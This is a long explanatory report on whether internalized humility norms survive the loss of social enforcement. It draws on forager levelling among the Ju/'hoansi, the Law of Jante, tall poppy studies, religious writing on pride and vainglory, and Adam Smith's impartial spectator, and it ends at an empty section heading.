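# Internalized humility norms and whether they outlast the loss of social enforcement

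## What are humility norms, and how do communities enforce them?

A humility norm is a shared rule that people should not boast or act superior, and a community enforces it by disapproving of those who do. Hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari have such a rule. Danes, Norwegians, Australians and New Zealanders are reputed to have one too, and religions that condemn pride teach something similar. The disapproval can be as mild as a joke or as severe as exile. People who grow up under a humility norm often come to hold it as their own value, or say they do. While the community still enforces the norm, it is hard to tell who believes in it and who is only avoiding disapproval. The difference should show when the disapproval stops. People have long asked whether modesty survives that change, and they have recently begun to ask the same about artificial agents that might not need anyone's approval.

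English speakers use "modesty" and "humility" almost interchangeably, but this report distinguishes them. *Modesty* is outward restraint in what a person shows or claims about their own merits. *Humility* is an inner attitude of not placing oneself above others or overrating one's merits. *Social enforcement* is other people's use of rewards and penalties, from praise and mockery to exclusion, to uphold a norm. *Internalization* is coming to follow a norm for its own sake, without external reward or penalty. Psychologists have several theories of how it happens and how it can stop partway.

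Modest conduct, a modest private opinion of oneself, and the motive behind both can persist or vanish independently. A pianist may wave away applause while thinking herself the best in the country, and a beginner who accurately rates his own playing as poor may brag to get a job. Two people may make the same self-deprecating remark, one because she fears ridicule and the other because she thinks boasting is wrong. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, in his 1999 book *Hierarchy in the Forest*, cites a case of modest conduct without the motive. The Arapaho, mounted hunters of North America, expected their chiefs to be strong towards whites and humble at home, and the chiefs hated the unassuming role.

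Communities can mock or punish only what they observe people saying and doing, so punishing boasting may reduce it without changing what anyone thinks of himself. Reports of how modestly people behave are therefore weak evidence of how humble they are, and even weaker evidence of how they would behave if the penalties went away.

### The ring, and the ways enforcement ends

In the second book of the *Republic*, Plato raises the general question of whether people would stay just if they could do wrong undetected. Glaucon, arguing a case that he wants Socrates to defeat, tells of a shepherd in Lydia (Gyges, in the usual retelling) who found a gold ring that made him invisible when he turned its setting towards his palm. The shepherd then seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man and an unjust man would end up doing the same things if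 each had such a ring. On this view, people are just only because they cannot do wrong and get away with it. Socrates spends much of the rest of the dialogue arguing that justice is good for the person who has it, whether or not gods and men notice.

The Ring of Gyges story is an awkward test of modesty because boasting, unlike theft, needs an audience. An invisible man who does not boast has shown only that he has nobody to boast to. One way to fix the test is to ask what he thinks of himself and how he treats people who cannot identify him. The other is to give him an audience that cannot punish him, which is roughly the shepherd's situation once he becomes king.

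Enforcement can end in at least four ways, and they remove different things:

- Anonymity hides the actor. The enforcers are still there and still disapprove, but they cannot attach the act to a name.
- A change of institution leaves the person in place and dissolves the machinery: a school drops a rule, or a village that used to settle matters by talk gets a police post.
- Departure from the community puts the person out of reach. It also delivers them to some other community with rules of its own, so an emigrant who stays modest may simply be obeying new neighbours, and one who turns boastful may be doing the same.
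- Power over the enforcers leaves everybody where they were and makes disapproval expensive to express.

None of the four directly changes how the person thinks. If a norm has become internal, it should survive all four, at least for a while. If it has not, each should bring out whatever the penalties were holding back, which depends a good deal on how the particular system worked.

### Levelling among foragers

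*Levelling* is collective action, such as ridicule or desertion, against someone who claims superiority. Its best-known description is Richard Lee's *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969). Lee was doing fieldwork with the Ju/'hoansi (called the !Kung Bushmen in older literature) and bought them the biggest ox he could find as thanks. He estimated its weight at 1,200 pounds, enough to give each of 150 guests at least four pounds of meat. For days afterwards, visitors told him he had bought a bag of bones. A Tswana cattle owner, whom Lee thought impartial, agreed with them, and an old man warned that so little meat would start a fight. By Christmas morning, Lee was tempted to spend the day in the bush with his wife. Then the butchers made the first cut, found about two inches of fat, and burst out laughing.

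When Lee asked for an explanation, a man named /gaugo described the procedure for an ordinary kill. The successful hunter comes home and sits in silence until somebody comes to his fire and asks what he saw. He answers that he is no good at hunting and saw nothing, or perhaps just a tiny animal. The visitor concludes that he has killed something big. In the morning four or five people go out with him to carry the meat, and they complain that he has dragged them all this way for a heap of bones. The hunter has to agree that the animal is worthless and propose leaving most of it to the hyenas. Then they butcher it, take it home, and everyone eats. Tomazo, a hunter and healer, explained that the insults are meant to curb arrogance and cool the hunter's heart. A young man who kills much meat begins to think of himself as a chief and of the others as his servants, he said, and "we refuse one who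 boasts, for someday his pride will make him kill somebody."

Neither the hunter nor his companions believe what the other says in this exchange. His understatement tells them he has made a kill, and his private estimate of it can be accurate, even smug, as long as he speaks modestly. They insult the meat whether or not he has boasted, even if he has just called himself useless. A Tswana man who hunted with the Ju/'hoansi told Lee that they also laughed at him all day when he missed. Insulting the meat is therefore less a penalty for boasting than a precaution that follows success.

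Lee's power over the people around him did not protect him from the joke. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles, and he could cut off anyone who did not cooperate, as he had done for short periods. People resented his presence at the water hole and dreaded his leaving. By his own account, he was "a perfect target". The episode involves only one man and one Christmas, and a joke was about the least risky sanction available (the old man who predicted a fight took care to add that nobody would fight Lee, since he was white). But it does show levelling directed upwards, at somebody who could retaliate.

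*Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, 1993) offers the most influential theory of such practices. Earlier anthropologists mostly thought foraging bands were equal because nomads cannot accumulate possessions and bands change membership too often for anyone to build a following. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm grants that these circumstances help, but notes that many settled farming peoples who store food are politically much the same. His own explanation is that humans by nature tend to seek dominance but also hate being dominated. One man facing a bully will often submit out of fear, but the members of a camp can combine to dominate the bully. Boehm calls the result a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, in which the rank and file keep would-be chiefs beneath them. Shared values, which he calls the egalitarian ethos, define what the group acts against: bullying, greed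 over meat, giving orders, and taking on airs.

The sanctions range from mild to severe. Course notes on Boehm from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville list cool greetings, criticism and ridicule, open disobedience, ostracism, desertion of the leader by the group, expulsion and execution. Most enforcement relies on the milder ones. Boehm retells an example from Jean Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with the Utku, an Inuit band of fewer than three dozen people in northern Canada. Inuttiaq, who led the band's prayers after its conversion to Christianity, began telling the congregation when to stand. At first people stood, but more and more of them stayed seated until most were ignoring him, and he stopped. This sanction took little effort because nobody had to accuse him of anything.

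Boehm adds that people who can predict a sanction will mostly avoid provoking it. A politically sensitive leader who wants to keep his position gives no orders and gives away what he has, whatever his temperament. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If no one in a camp boasts, a visiting anthropologist cannot tell whether people long to boast and do not dare, have lost the taste for it, or never had much. Boehm thinks the drive to dominate is still there, and he cites the return of steep hierarchy after the spread of farming as part of his case. Robert Kelly, who wrote a standard survey of foragers, accepts that humans compete but denies that they have an innate disposition to dominance, and he holds that neither equality nor hierarchy is the natural human condition. If Boehm is right about the drive, then modest conduct under levelling is largely suppression, and we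 should expect trouble whenever the coalition weakens.

The evidence for the theory covers many societies, but mostly in little detail. Boehm searched library sources on hundreds of societies for any description of the control of upstarts, but he did not draw a proper cross-cultural sample. Several hundred forager ethnographies yielded only a few detailed accounts of conflict in open political crises. Accounts as full as Lee's are rare, and sources often give only a line, such as the report that the Netsilik Inuit once executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them.

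### What the Ju/'hoansi actually punished

Polly Wiessner, who worked with the Ju/'hoansi for some thirty years, analysed 308 conversations from her field notes in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005). Of these, 152 were from 1974 and 156 from 1996–1997, and each had more than three people present. People criticised somebody in 171 of the conversations (56%) and praised somebody in 22 (7%). Someone praised generosity only once. She thinks people withhold praise deliberately, because thanking a man for meat implies that he has done something more than routine and puts the eater in his debt. Ju/'hoan enforcement therefore relied overwhelmingly on penalties.

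The 171 conversations raised 235 separate issues. "Big-shot behaviour", the nearest of Wiessner's categories to boasting and acting superior, accounted for 29 of them, about one in eight. Neglect of kin was the most common complaint, with 43. So the people whose put-downs became the textbook example of enforced humility mostly criticized each other for other things. But big-shot behaviour differed from most other offences in who responded to it. A coalition, which Wiessner defines as three or more people acting jointly, responded in all 29 cases, while individuals made 31 of the 43 complaints about kin obligations. Men and women were equally likely to criticize a big shot.

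The sanction usually started with humour. Across all offences, 22% of cases involved mocking, joking or pantomime, 41% outright criticism, 35% harsh criticism and 2% criticism plus violence. People used pantomime mainly against big shots. If the target ignored the sanction, it became harsher within days. Wiessner describes two men who persisted. People refused to share meat with one, and he left for a few weeks until tempers cooled. The other slaughtered one of his few cattle and distributed the meat. In what looks like the same case, she writes that a respected leader sat silently through extensive criticism, then remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously and killed it. The remark gave him a pretext for conforming.

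People who kept showing off thus risked more than embarrassment. Among people who live by sharing, angering others means getting less food and less help. The punishers risked less, but their camp could lose a good hunter or split in two, and quarrels could turn violent. Anyone who criticized too often or too harshly became known as an "angry, sharp, or biting thing". Wiessner found that 11 of 124 cases of group punishment had bad consequences for the punishers. Several Ju/'hoansi habits kept that number down. Some of those present usually stayed out of it, so that the target still had friends in camp, and nobody punished them for staying out. The senior owner of the land refrained in 28 of the 45 group punishments at which he was present.

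In 39% of the 171 cases, the target heard the criticism but gave no visible response, and in 13% the target took or contemplated corrective action. Wiessner guesses that about a third of the silent ones changed their behaviour later. If she is right, criticism reformed about a quarter of offenders. Group criticism worked better than individual complaint, with 30% of targets giving no visible response to a coalition, compared with 63% to a lone critic. She notes that offenders commonly broke the same norms again over the years. Singh and Garfield (2022), who studied penalties among the Mentawai of Indonesia, think her results suggest that the verbal sanctions had limited effect.

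That reading is fair for people who had already offended. It applies less well to everyone else, because the count leaves out anyone deterred by the prospect of pantomime. Wiessner herself credits punishment with maintaining equality "despite tendencies to show off". The repeat offenders are evidence against any strong claim that everyone had internalized the norm, since some people in these camps had lived under it all their lives, had been punished for breaking it, and still needed reminding.

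Wiessner's figures also indicate that the Ju/'hoansi resented people for claiming to be above others or failing to share, rather than for skill or wealth as such. The little praise she recorded went to achievements in hunting, music, healing and exchange. People whom their campmates rated as "strong", meaning skilled and influential, drew criticism about twice as often as average people did, yet they kept their good names. Wiessner suspects that a bit of public mockery even helped them by making them look like equals. Some brought themselves down to the others' level by getting drunk or playing the fool. The Ju/'hoansi also accepted that some people would have more than others after meeting their obligations. In the 15 complaints that they put down to plain jealousy over possessions, including false accusations of big-shot behaviour, others told the accuser to keep quiet. But Tomazo's explanation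 to Lee is slightly at odds with this. If success is what makes a man arrogant, then success is already suspicious, and people insult him before he has shown any arrogance.

There is little other data of this kind, but these numbers are limited because they come from notes taken for another purpose. Wiessner did not sample at random, several conversations could concern a single transgression, and she did not claim to be fluent in the language. She recorded only groups, so she would have missed much of what people said in pairs, and no one's notes can record the quiet withdrawal of help. She reports significance tests but asks readers to rely on the descriptive figures.

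It is unclear how well the Ju/'hoansi represent foragers in general. In *Fiercely Egalitarian*, Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025) began with a worldwide search of ethnographies of hunter-gatherers. The first 400 paragraphs they coded contained little mention of egalitarianism and more descriptions of hierarchy, though they warn that their search terms may have biased the result. They then focused on four African peoples, coding 666 paragraphs from 73 documents and keeping the 543 that mentioned at least one relevant practice. A second coder checked a tenth of the material and agreed in 81.4% of cases. Passages about reinforcing social norms, which include ridicule and disapproval, made up 72% of the retained paragraphs on the Mbuti of the Congo forest, 48% of those on the Hadza of Tanzania, 45% on the San (the wider group to which the Ju/'hoansi belong) and 30% on the Okiek of Kenya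 and Tanzania. These percentages measure what anthropologists chose to write down, and the Hadza figure is based on only 33 paragraphs.

The differences in how these communities enforce humility are more informative than the percentages. The Mbuti exaggerate their ridicule until the target laughs too, which limits resentment. Any Mbuti may also stand in the middle of the camp and harangue the rest. The San gossip and make up songs about the offender. The Hadza, who put more weight on individual autonomy and less on commitment to others, move away from a domineering man, and everyone knows that every other man owns a bow and poisoned arrows. The Okiek, who hold rights over particular tracts of forest and inherit beehives and livestock, rely much more on councils of elders, who set compensation. A Hadza man who stops boasting because of the arrows and an Mbuti man who stops because he has learned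 to laugh at himself might behave alike in camp, but there is no reason to expect them to behave alike elsewhere.

Societies can also remain fairly equal without strict enforcement. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) follows the anthropologist Susan Kent in distinguishing "strong" from "weak" egalitarianism. Weakly egalitarian societies may generally lack both strict norm enforcement and differences of wealth, rank and power. This is a problem for the view that only levelling prevents foraging bands from having chiefs, but it does not show that people in these societies are humble. They may just have little to be superior about. Other critics doubt that today's foragers, many of whom live on marginal land beside farmers, are a good guide to the human past. Their doubts count against Boehm's claims about early human history but do not affect Wiessner's evidence from conversations.

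### The Law of Jante

Wiessner thought that the Ju/'hoan methods would fail in a larger society where people move about less. The Law of Jante describes how something similar might work in a small industrial town, where people can't move camp for a few weeks until tempers cool. It comes from *A Fugitive Crosses His Tracks*, a 1933 novel by Aksel Sandemose, a Danish-born writer who had settled in Norway. Sandemose invented the town of Jante, drawing on the Danish town where he grew up. The narrator, who has killed a man, looks back on his childhood there for an explanation and sets out the town's unwritten code in ten commandments. The reader is not to think that he is anybody, that he is as good as "us", that he is cleverer or knows more than us, or that he can teach us anything, and the other commandments are similar.

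Everybody in Jante both enforces the code and suffers from it, without a chief or a court. When a child or a workmate shows some sign of thinking well of himself, others belittle him and hint at something worse. Sandemose adds a further rule, a kind of penal code, in which the townspeople suggest to the offender that they know a thing or two about him. Threatening to inform on someone in this way involves almost no effort or risk for the speaker, and it works on anyone with something to hide.

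Most of Jante's commandments forbid a belief, which is unusual. A Ju/'hoan hunter may think what he likes about his kill as long as he calls it tiny, but a citizen of Jante is not supposed to think well of himself. His neighbours can still judge only his conduct, so they must punish signs of the belief, and they can easily see signs where there are none. A person who internalizes such a code acquires a low opinion of himself along with good manners. The novel's narrator left the town long ago and still has not got free of it. This deserves some respect as a novelist's judgement on what leaving can and cannot do, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a story that an angry man wrote about his home town.

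The popularity of the phrase "Law of Jante" does not show that Scandinavians have internalized a humility norm. The phrase caught on because readers recognized something in it, but a phrase can spread among people who reject the rule it names, and Scandinavians commonly use this one as a reproach. A Dane who complains about the Law of Jante is reporting what he thinks other Danes believe. Most of his neighbours may be complaining too, each keeping quiet about a promotion for fear of the rest. The norm would then be strongly enforced but barely internalized. Surveys could separate these possibilities only by asking what a person believes, what he thinks his neighbours believe, and how he actually behaves. Even then, the wording could mislead. Sandemose wrote the commandments as satire, so someone who refuses to endorse "you are not to think you are anybody" may still wince when a colleague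 mentions her prize.

### Tall poppies

Australians and New Zealanders call a conspicuously successful person a tall poppy, and use "tall poppy syndrome" for the habit of cutting such people down. The image appears much earlier in Livy's history of Rome, where the tyrant Tarquin fails to take the town of Gabii by force, and his son Sextus gets in by posing as a refugee and rises to command there. When Sextus sends a messenger to ask what to do next, Tarquin says nothing and knocks the heads off the tallest poppies in his garden. Sextus understands and gets rid of the town's leading men, after which Gabii passes to Rome. Livy has a king and his son do the cutting, while the modern phrase describes cutting by schoolmates, colleagues and newspapers, which more closely resembles Boehm's upside-down pyramid.

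Norman Feather, a psychologist at Flinders University in Adelaide, tested the tall poppy idea in experiments. In work published in 1989, he gave several hundred South Australian students short descriptions of either a high achiever or an average one who then suffered a setback. Readers reported more pleasure at the high achiever's fall than at the average person's, and more when the high achiever dropped to the middle of the class than when he dropped to the bottom. The students seemed to want the tall poppy brought down to the level of the others but no lower, which is also what the Ju/'hoansi mostly wanted for their big shots. If the students had simply hated success, they should have enjoyed the longer drop at least as much. In another study, the character was caught cheating in an exam, and readers were harsher towards the high achiever than the average one for the same offence.

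Students in Feather's experiments who were more pleased by one misfortune than by another may still have been sorry about both. A comparison among students in Adelaide also cannot show that Australians resent success more than other people do, as the national stereotype holds. Nor did the students punish anyone. They had no tie to the character in the story, risked nothing by disapproving of him and withheld nothing from him. Feather measured people's readiness to approve of sanctions, whereas Wiessner, although her sampling was rough, recorded actual sanctions and who bore the burden of imposing them.

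Feather's later research shifted from how high a person's status was to whether they deserved it. In a 2002 article with Rebecca Sherman, he varied how hard a successful student had worked before failing an important examination. Undeserved success drew resentment, and pleasure at the later failure was associated more with resentment than with envy. Many people seem to enjoy a fall when it corrects an undeserved success, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they want to cut down every tall poppy.

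These scenarios did not compare the effects of deserving success and boasting about it, which are different things. A person can boast about success he fully earned, or never mention wealth he inherited. The Ju/'hoansi would have mocked the first person until he was quiet and expected the second to share his meat. The experiments suggest that Australians resent unearned success more than earned success, but they leave open how far a hard-working winner can avoid resentment by not talking about his success.

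## What do religions that condemn pride ask of a person nobody is watching?

A Ju/'hoan camp can mock a man only for what somebody sees or hears him do. Christianity, Islam, Judaism and Buddhism condemn pride as a state of mind, which a person can be in while alone. Some of their writers closely studied pride in people who were alone. In the fourth century, thousands of Christians moved to the Egyptian desert to live as monks, alone or in scattered settlements. They still wanted praise there, and they left behind a good deal of advice about that wish.

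### Vainglory in the desert

Evagrius gave up a promising church career in Constantinople and later settled in Egypt, where he died in 399. His manual *Praktikos* sorts a monk's temptations into eight kinds of thought. The last two are *vainglory*, the desire for other people's praise, and *pride*, which leads a monk to take credit for what God has done and to despise the other monks for not seeing it his way. The vain monk daydreams that women are healed, demons cry out, and a crowd tries to touch his clothes. People come to his door to make him a priest, and when he resists, they carry him off by force. He behaves modestly even in the daydream, and presumably enjoys imagining his refusal.

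These thoughts come to monks who are doing well. A man struggling with hunger or lust has little to admire in himself, but once he has overcome them, he can admire his victory. In another treatise, which *vainglory and pride* (2018) translates in part, Evagrius describes the defeated demons joining forces with vainglory to get back into the soul. This is why he complains in *Praktikos* that whatever a monk does to get rid of vainglory gives him something new to be vain about. He thought a monk could escape this through spiritual contemplation, because a person who has tasted it will find none of the rewards of vainglory worth having.

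John Cassian lived among the Egyptian monks and later wrote for monasteries in Gaul. In *Of the Spirit of Vainglory*, the eleventh book of his *Institutes*, he says that most vices weaken when a person has beaten them or moved away from whatever provoked them. Vainglory does not, because it grows out of the person's own virtues, which he takes with him. A monk may be vain about smart clothes or shabby ones, and about fasting openly or hiding his fast to avoid praise. Cassian's elders compared the vice to an onion, which has another skin under each one you peel off. Some monks persuaded themselves that they would have won riches and honours in the world, and then took pride in having given them up.

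He also tells of an elder at Scetis, one of the desert settlements, who went to visit a monk and heard him muttering inside his cell. The elder listened at the door, expecting scripture, but the monk was preaching a rousing sermon to an imaginary congregation. The monk then played the deacon and dismissed the catechumens, the unbaptized people who had to leave before the Eucharist. When the elder knocked, the monk worried about what he had heard and asked how long he had been standing there. The elder said he had arrived only for the dismissal. The monk had been preaching to an *imagined audience*, which means people, real or fictional, whose reaction a person pictures when nobody is present.

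These reports are decent evidence that removing the human audience does not remove the wish for admiration, at least not quickly. They don't show how common the wish was, because both men wrote to warn beginners and so collected failures. The monks also hadn't wholly lost their audience. Famous hermits drew visitors, and bishops ordained monks against their wishes (Cassian admits, with some shame, that he failed to avoid ordination himself). A monk who daydreamed of a crowd at his door was therefore partly anticipating something that could happen. A castaway with no hope of rescue would be a better test, because he could not expect anyone to admire him later.

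### Humble manners and proud hearts

Augustine of Hippo, a bishop in Roman North Africa, explained in his *Confessions*, written around 400, why it is hard to test one's own attachment to praise. A man can find out whether he is attached to riches by giving them away, but to find out whether he can do without praise, he would have to live so badly that nobody praised him, which is absurd. Augustine adds that people often take pride in their contempt for vainglory. In *The City of God* he calls pride the beginning of sin and defines it as a craving for undue exaltation, in which the soul abandons God and tries to be its own foundation. Gregory the Great, pope from 590 to 604, took pride off the list of principal vices and set it above them as their queen, with vainglory as the first of her seven offspring.

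In Book XII of the *Institutes*, Cassian had already called pride the last vice a monk fights, the first in origin, and the most dangerous to people near perfection. His example is Lucifer, an angel who in Cassian's account fell through the single thought that his splendour was his own and that he needed nobody's help to keep it.

In the sixth century, Benedict of Nursia wrote a rule for monks that trains them against pride in twelve steps. The first is the fear of God, followed by steps that include obedience, confessing secret thoughts to the abbot, and contentment with the worst of everything. At the seventh, the monk must believe, as well as say, that he is lower than everyone else. Most of the later steps concern conduct. He speaks little, seldom laughs, and at the twelfth keeps his head bowed and his eyes on the ground wherever he is, even in the garden or on the road. Benedict promises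 that a monk who completes the steps will do from love and habit what he used to do from fear of hell. This is a bold claim about internalization, and an abbot could hardly check it, because a monk who still acts from fear behaves the same way as one who no longer does.

In *Humility*, a question in his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas lists Benedict's steps of humility in reverse, from lowered eyes to the fear of God. He thinks that grace works on a person from the inside out, but that human effort starts with controlling gestures and speech and only later roots out the pride within. A novice who acts humbly before he feels humble is therefore not a hypocrite. But Aquinas agrees with Augustine that pretended humility is great pride, since it aims at glory.

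Aquinas defines humility as the virtue that governs a person's desires by restraining him from striving for great things beyond his measure. He knows where to stop because he knows his own defects, and the whole disposition is rooted in reverence for God. Magnanimity, its companion virtue, pushes people towards great things that are within reason, so a humble man may be ambitious. He doesn't have to believe anything false, and he may recognize the gifts God has given him and even prefer them to those he sees in others. When he places himself below his neighbour, he compares his faults, which are his own, with what God has put in the neighbour. This seems to rescue Benedict's seventh step, though a monk who ranks himself last on these terms has changed the comparison more than he has lowered his opinion of himself. Philosophers still dispute whether modesty requires a low opinion of oneself.

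Muslim and Jewish writers were also suspicious of humble appearances. Al-Ghazali, in *Revival of Religious Learnings*, written around 1100, separates *kibr*, the inner feeling of superiority, from *takabbur*, the conduct that expresses it. Kibr requires a proud person, something to be proud of and somebody to look down on, whereas self-admiration requires only the person. A hermit can have both, since the people he looks down on need not be present. Al-Ghazali counts learning and piety among the chief causes of kibr, and tells of a devout man who was shaded by a cloud. A notorious sinner sat down beside him, hoping that God would show mercy to anyone in such company. The devout man sent him away, and God then forgave the sinner and moved the cloud over to him. In another passage, Jesus rebukes men who dress as hermits but have the hearts of wild beasts, and tells them to dress like kings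 and soften their hearts instead.

Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist and philosopher, generally advised a middle course between extremes of character. In his law code, the *Mishneh Torah*, he makes an exception for pride and says a person should go all the way to lowliness of spirit. His commentary on the Mishnah retells the story of a pious man who, when asked about the happiest day of his life, described lying in rags in the worst part of a ship when a rich passenger urinated on him. He was overjoyed to find that he did not mind. Cassian's elders might have seen another layer of vainglory in this, since the man was delighted to discover how humble he had become.

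All these writers support the claim that outward modesty can be a form of pride. But this suspicion is easy to overuse. If boasting is a sign of pride and refusing to boast may be one too, no conduct can clear a person of pride, and an observer who wants to think badly of a quiet man can always interpret his silence as pride.

### The observer who cannot be evaded

In 1095 al-Ghazali left one of the most prestigious teaching posts in Baghdad after deciding, as he later wrote, that he was teaching for the sake of his reputation. In *The Condemnation of Status and Fame* (abridged online translation, 2014), he observes that people want renown even in lands they know they will never visit, among people they will never meet. He gives two reasons. The first is fear that they may lose what they have or have to move, in which case a good name in a distant country would be useful. The second is that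 the soul desires perfection for its own sake and enjoys any sign of it, including power over other people's hearts.

The difference between the fear and the love of perfection matters for anyone who no longer needs other people. Al-Ghazali's cure for the love of status is to live in obscurity and stop wanting what others have, because a person who can do without people can also do without their esteem. This should work on the fear, but it is less clear why it should work on the love of perfection, which he says is not a means to anything else.

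*Riya* is the display of piety to win people's regard, for example by praying more carefully because someone has come in. In the *Revival*'s chapter on power and show, al-Ghazali quotes the Prophet Muhammad, who called it harder to detect than black ants moving over a smooth stone on the darkest night. Even a little of it counts as setting up a partner beside God. The remedy is to worship in the same way whether or not people are there, but the believer must remember that he still has an audience in God, whose standards are higher. *The Book of Riya'* urges the reader to feel shame before God, who surveys his heart, rather than look to people who can neither benefit nor protect him. One of the early Muslims al-Ghazali quotes asks why a man should mind people's criticism if God praises him. Another wants his hearers to be unknown on earth and known in heaven.

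Benedict's ladder rests on the same idea. At the first step, the monk considers that God is always looking at him and that angels report his deeds day and night. Maimonides, in *The Guide of the Perplexed*, notes that people do not sit and move at home as they would before a great king. He argues that they should remember that a greater king is always with them, and that those who do will be as modest in private as in company.

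A God who sees everything fills the main gaps in human enforcement. He would know whether a Ju/'hoan hunter who called his kill tiny was privately proud of it. A believer cannot become anonymous to God, move out of his reach or gain power over him, and would still be watched if the monastery closed. But this enforcement depends on the person believing in God and keeping him in mind, which may be why Benedict's first step of humility warns the monk never to forget.

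A devout man alone in his cell therefore believes he is watched more closely than anyone in a Kalahari camp. If he is modest there, he may have stopped needing approval, or he may only need God's. Adam Smith's later idea of a spectator inside the mind raises a similar doubt. The texts ask for more than good behaviour under surveillance. Evagrius wrote that a person should choose the good for its own sake, and Benedict expected love to replace fear. But as long as a monk believes, nobody else can tell whether he is humble out of love for humility or fear of hell. The traditions also do not value independence in general. Al-Ghazali recommends needing nothing from people, while Cassian says an angel became the devil by thinking he needed nothing from God.

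Some evidence suggests that believers react to God as an observer. In *Like a Camera in the Sky?* (2012), Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan reported experiments in which thoughts of God made believers more conscious of how they appeared to others. Reminders of God also made them more likely to claim, on a questionnaire, small everyday virtues that few people consistently have. If the finding is right, the thought of being watched led believers to present themselves as better than they were, which is nearly the opposite of what Benedict wanted from it. The result should be treated with caution, because other researchers have had trouble repeating some well-known experiments that use subtle religious reminders.

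### Conceit without a judge

Early Buddhism has no creator who judges people. Its Pali-language scriptures list ten fetters that bind a person to rebirth and fall away in stages. Belief in a permanent self is among the first to go, and sensual desire and ill will go later. *Mana*, usually translated as conceit, is one of the last five, which only a fully awakened person has shed. It covers the thoughts "I am equal" and "I am worse" as well as "I am better". By this standard, Benedict's monk, who sincerely believes he is the lowest of men, is still conceited because he is comparing himself with others.

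In one Buddhist discourse, a sick monk called Khemaka tells some elders that he no longer takes his body, feelings or thoughts to be his self, but that a sense of "I am" still clings to him, as the smell of the cleaning agent clings to a washed cloth. In another, the monk Anuruddha tells the Buddha's disciple Sariputta that he can see a thousand worlds and has tireless energy, but that his mind is still not free. Sariputta replies that the remark about the thousand worlds is his conceit. A third discourse describes monks who live in the forest or wear rags and look down on those who don't. These cases resemble the experience of the Egyptian monks, which suggests that vanity in solitude has less to do with Christian demons than with strenuous self-improvement.

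A Buddhist monk has no judge to please, because karma brings good and bad results without anyone's verdict. Still, he is not quite unobserved. A discourse on what should govern a monk living alone lists his own conscience, the Buddha's teaching and "the world", which includes gods and ascetics with psychic powers who can read his mind. The monastic code adds human enforcement. A monk who knowingly makes a false claim to a higher spiritual state is expelled, and even a true claim is a lesser offence if he makes it to someone outside the order. These observers matter only until the end of the path, when a person no longer ranks himself against anyone and so has no rank for approval to support. Of the ideals described here, this one comes closest to modesty that needs no audience, but the evidence that anyone has reached it is scripture and reputation.

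### Are religious people humbler?

Asking people how humble they are is unlikely to work well, particularly with the devout, who know what the answer ought to be. Researchers can instead have people rate both themselves and others, then compare the ratings. Wade Rowatt and colleagues did this with students in *On Being Holier-than-Thou or Humbler-than-Thee* (2002). The students on the whole thought they kept the biblical commandments better than others did, and the gap was wider among the more devout. Jochen Gebauer, Constantine Sedikides and Alexandra Schrade similarly found in *Christian Self-Enhancement* (2017) that Christians rated themselves above average especially in the qualities their religion values most.

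Some of these people may have rated themselves accurately. A devout student probably keeps the commandments better than most, and Aquinas would allow her to recognize this as long as she gave God the credit, though she would still fall short of Benedict's seventh step. The ratings are evidence against the simple expectation that a religion that condemns pride will produce believers who think less well of themselves.

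In *Mind-Body Practices and the Self* (2018), Gebauer and other colleagues also tested practices with Indian and Buddhist roots. They followed 93 yoga students over 15 weeks and 162 meditators over four weeks. People rated themselves more favourably just after practice than when they had not been practising. These were ordinary students of yoga and meditation, far from full awakening, so a Buddhist who remembered Anuruddha would have expected this result.

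In all these studies, people filled in questionnaires for a researcher, and the believers among them could suppose that God also saw their answers. To find out whether religious training makes people humble without an observer, researchers would have to study people who had that training but no longer believe.

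## How does an enforced norm become a person's own value?

Religious believers think God sees them even when they are alone. Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, that people who grow up in society also imagine an onlooker, the impartial spectator, who knows the facts and takes nobody's side. He thought conscience consists largely of seeing oneself as this spectator would.

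### The man within the breast

Smith thought that a person raised in solitude would have no more idea of his own character than of his own face. Someone raised among other people sees them approve of some things he does and recoil from others, learns to predict their reactions, and begins to judge himself as he thinks they would. Smith thought parents were too indulgent to teach this well, so a child mostly starts to learn it at school, where he has to tone his feelings down to a level his playmates will tolerate if he wants them to like him. After long practice, a person of firm character behaves nearly the same alone as in company.

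Smith separates the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness, which is the wish to deserve praise even if nobody gives it. Suppose seven-year-old Ruth says she is the best reader in her class, and her grandmother scolds her for boasting. If Ruth only wants praise, she will learn to look modest when her grandmother is listening. But if she wants to deserve it, and has come to dislike boasting in other children, she will be ashamed to catch herself boasting anywhere. Smith thought Nature gave us both desires, and later writers attributed them to natural selection. He also answered Glaucon by arguing that a wrongdoer who is certain he will never be found out still knows what people would think of him if they knew.

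A person can want to be praiseworthy without being humble, though. When Smith's good man does something fine in secret, he imagines the approval he would get if people knew of it, and he "applauds and admires himself". (The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed an innate brain signal, Approval Reward, that would make imagined approval pleasant in this way.) Cassian's monk was enjoying something similar when he preached to an imagined congregation in his cell. Unlike that congregation, an impartial spectator can withhold approval. Whether Ruth's spectator withholds it from boasters presumably depends on what she has learned from the real spectators around her.

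Smith also thought the inner judge depended partly on the outer ones. When everyone around a man condemns him, Smith wrote, the inner judge acquits him only "with fear and hesitation". Smith believed that we overrate the good we have done when we are alone, and that the inner judge needs to be woken by real people, preferably strangers who will not indulge us. He therefore advised anyone enjoying good fortune to avoid flatterers and spend time with people who do not depend on him. If he was right, even well-internalized modesty will weaken when nobody is there to correct it.

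Smith made a partial exception for people who can be certain of their own merit. He thought mathematicians care much less than poets about public opinion because they can prove their results, and he had found their manners simple and friendly. Poets can't prove that a poem is good, so in his account they fret about reviews and form cliques against their rivals. This is weak evidence that people who need no approval can be modest, because it rests on Smith's acquaintances and on Newton, whom he imagined as untroubled by neglect. Newton is a poor example, since he fought Leibniz for years over who had invented the calculus.

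### Compliance, identification and internalization

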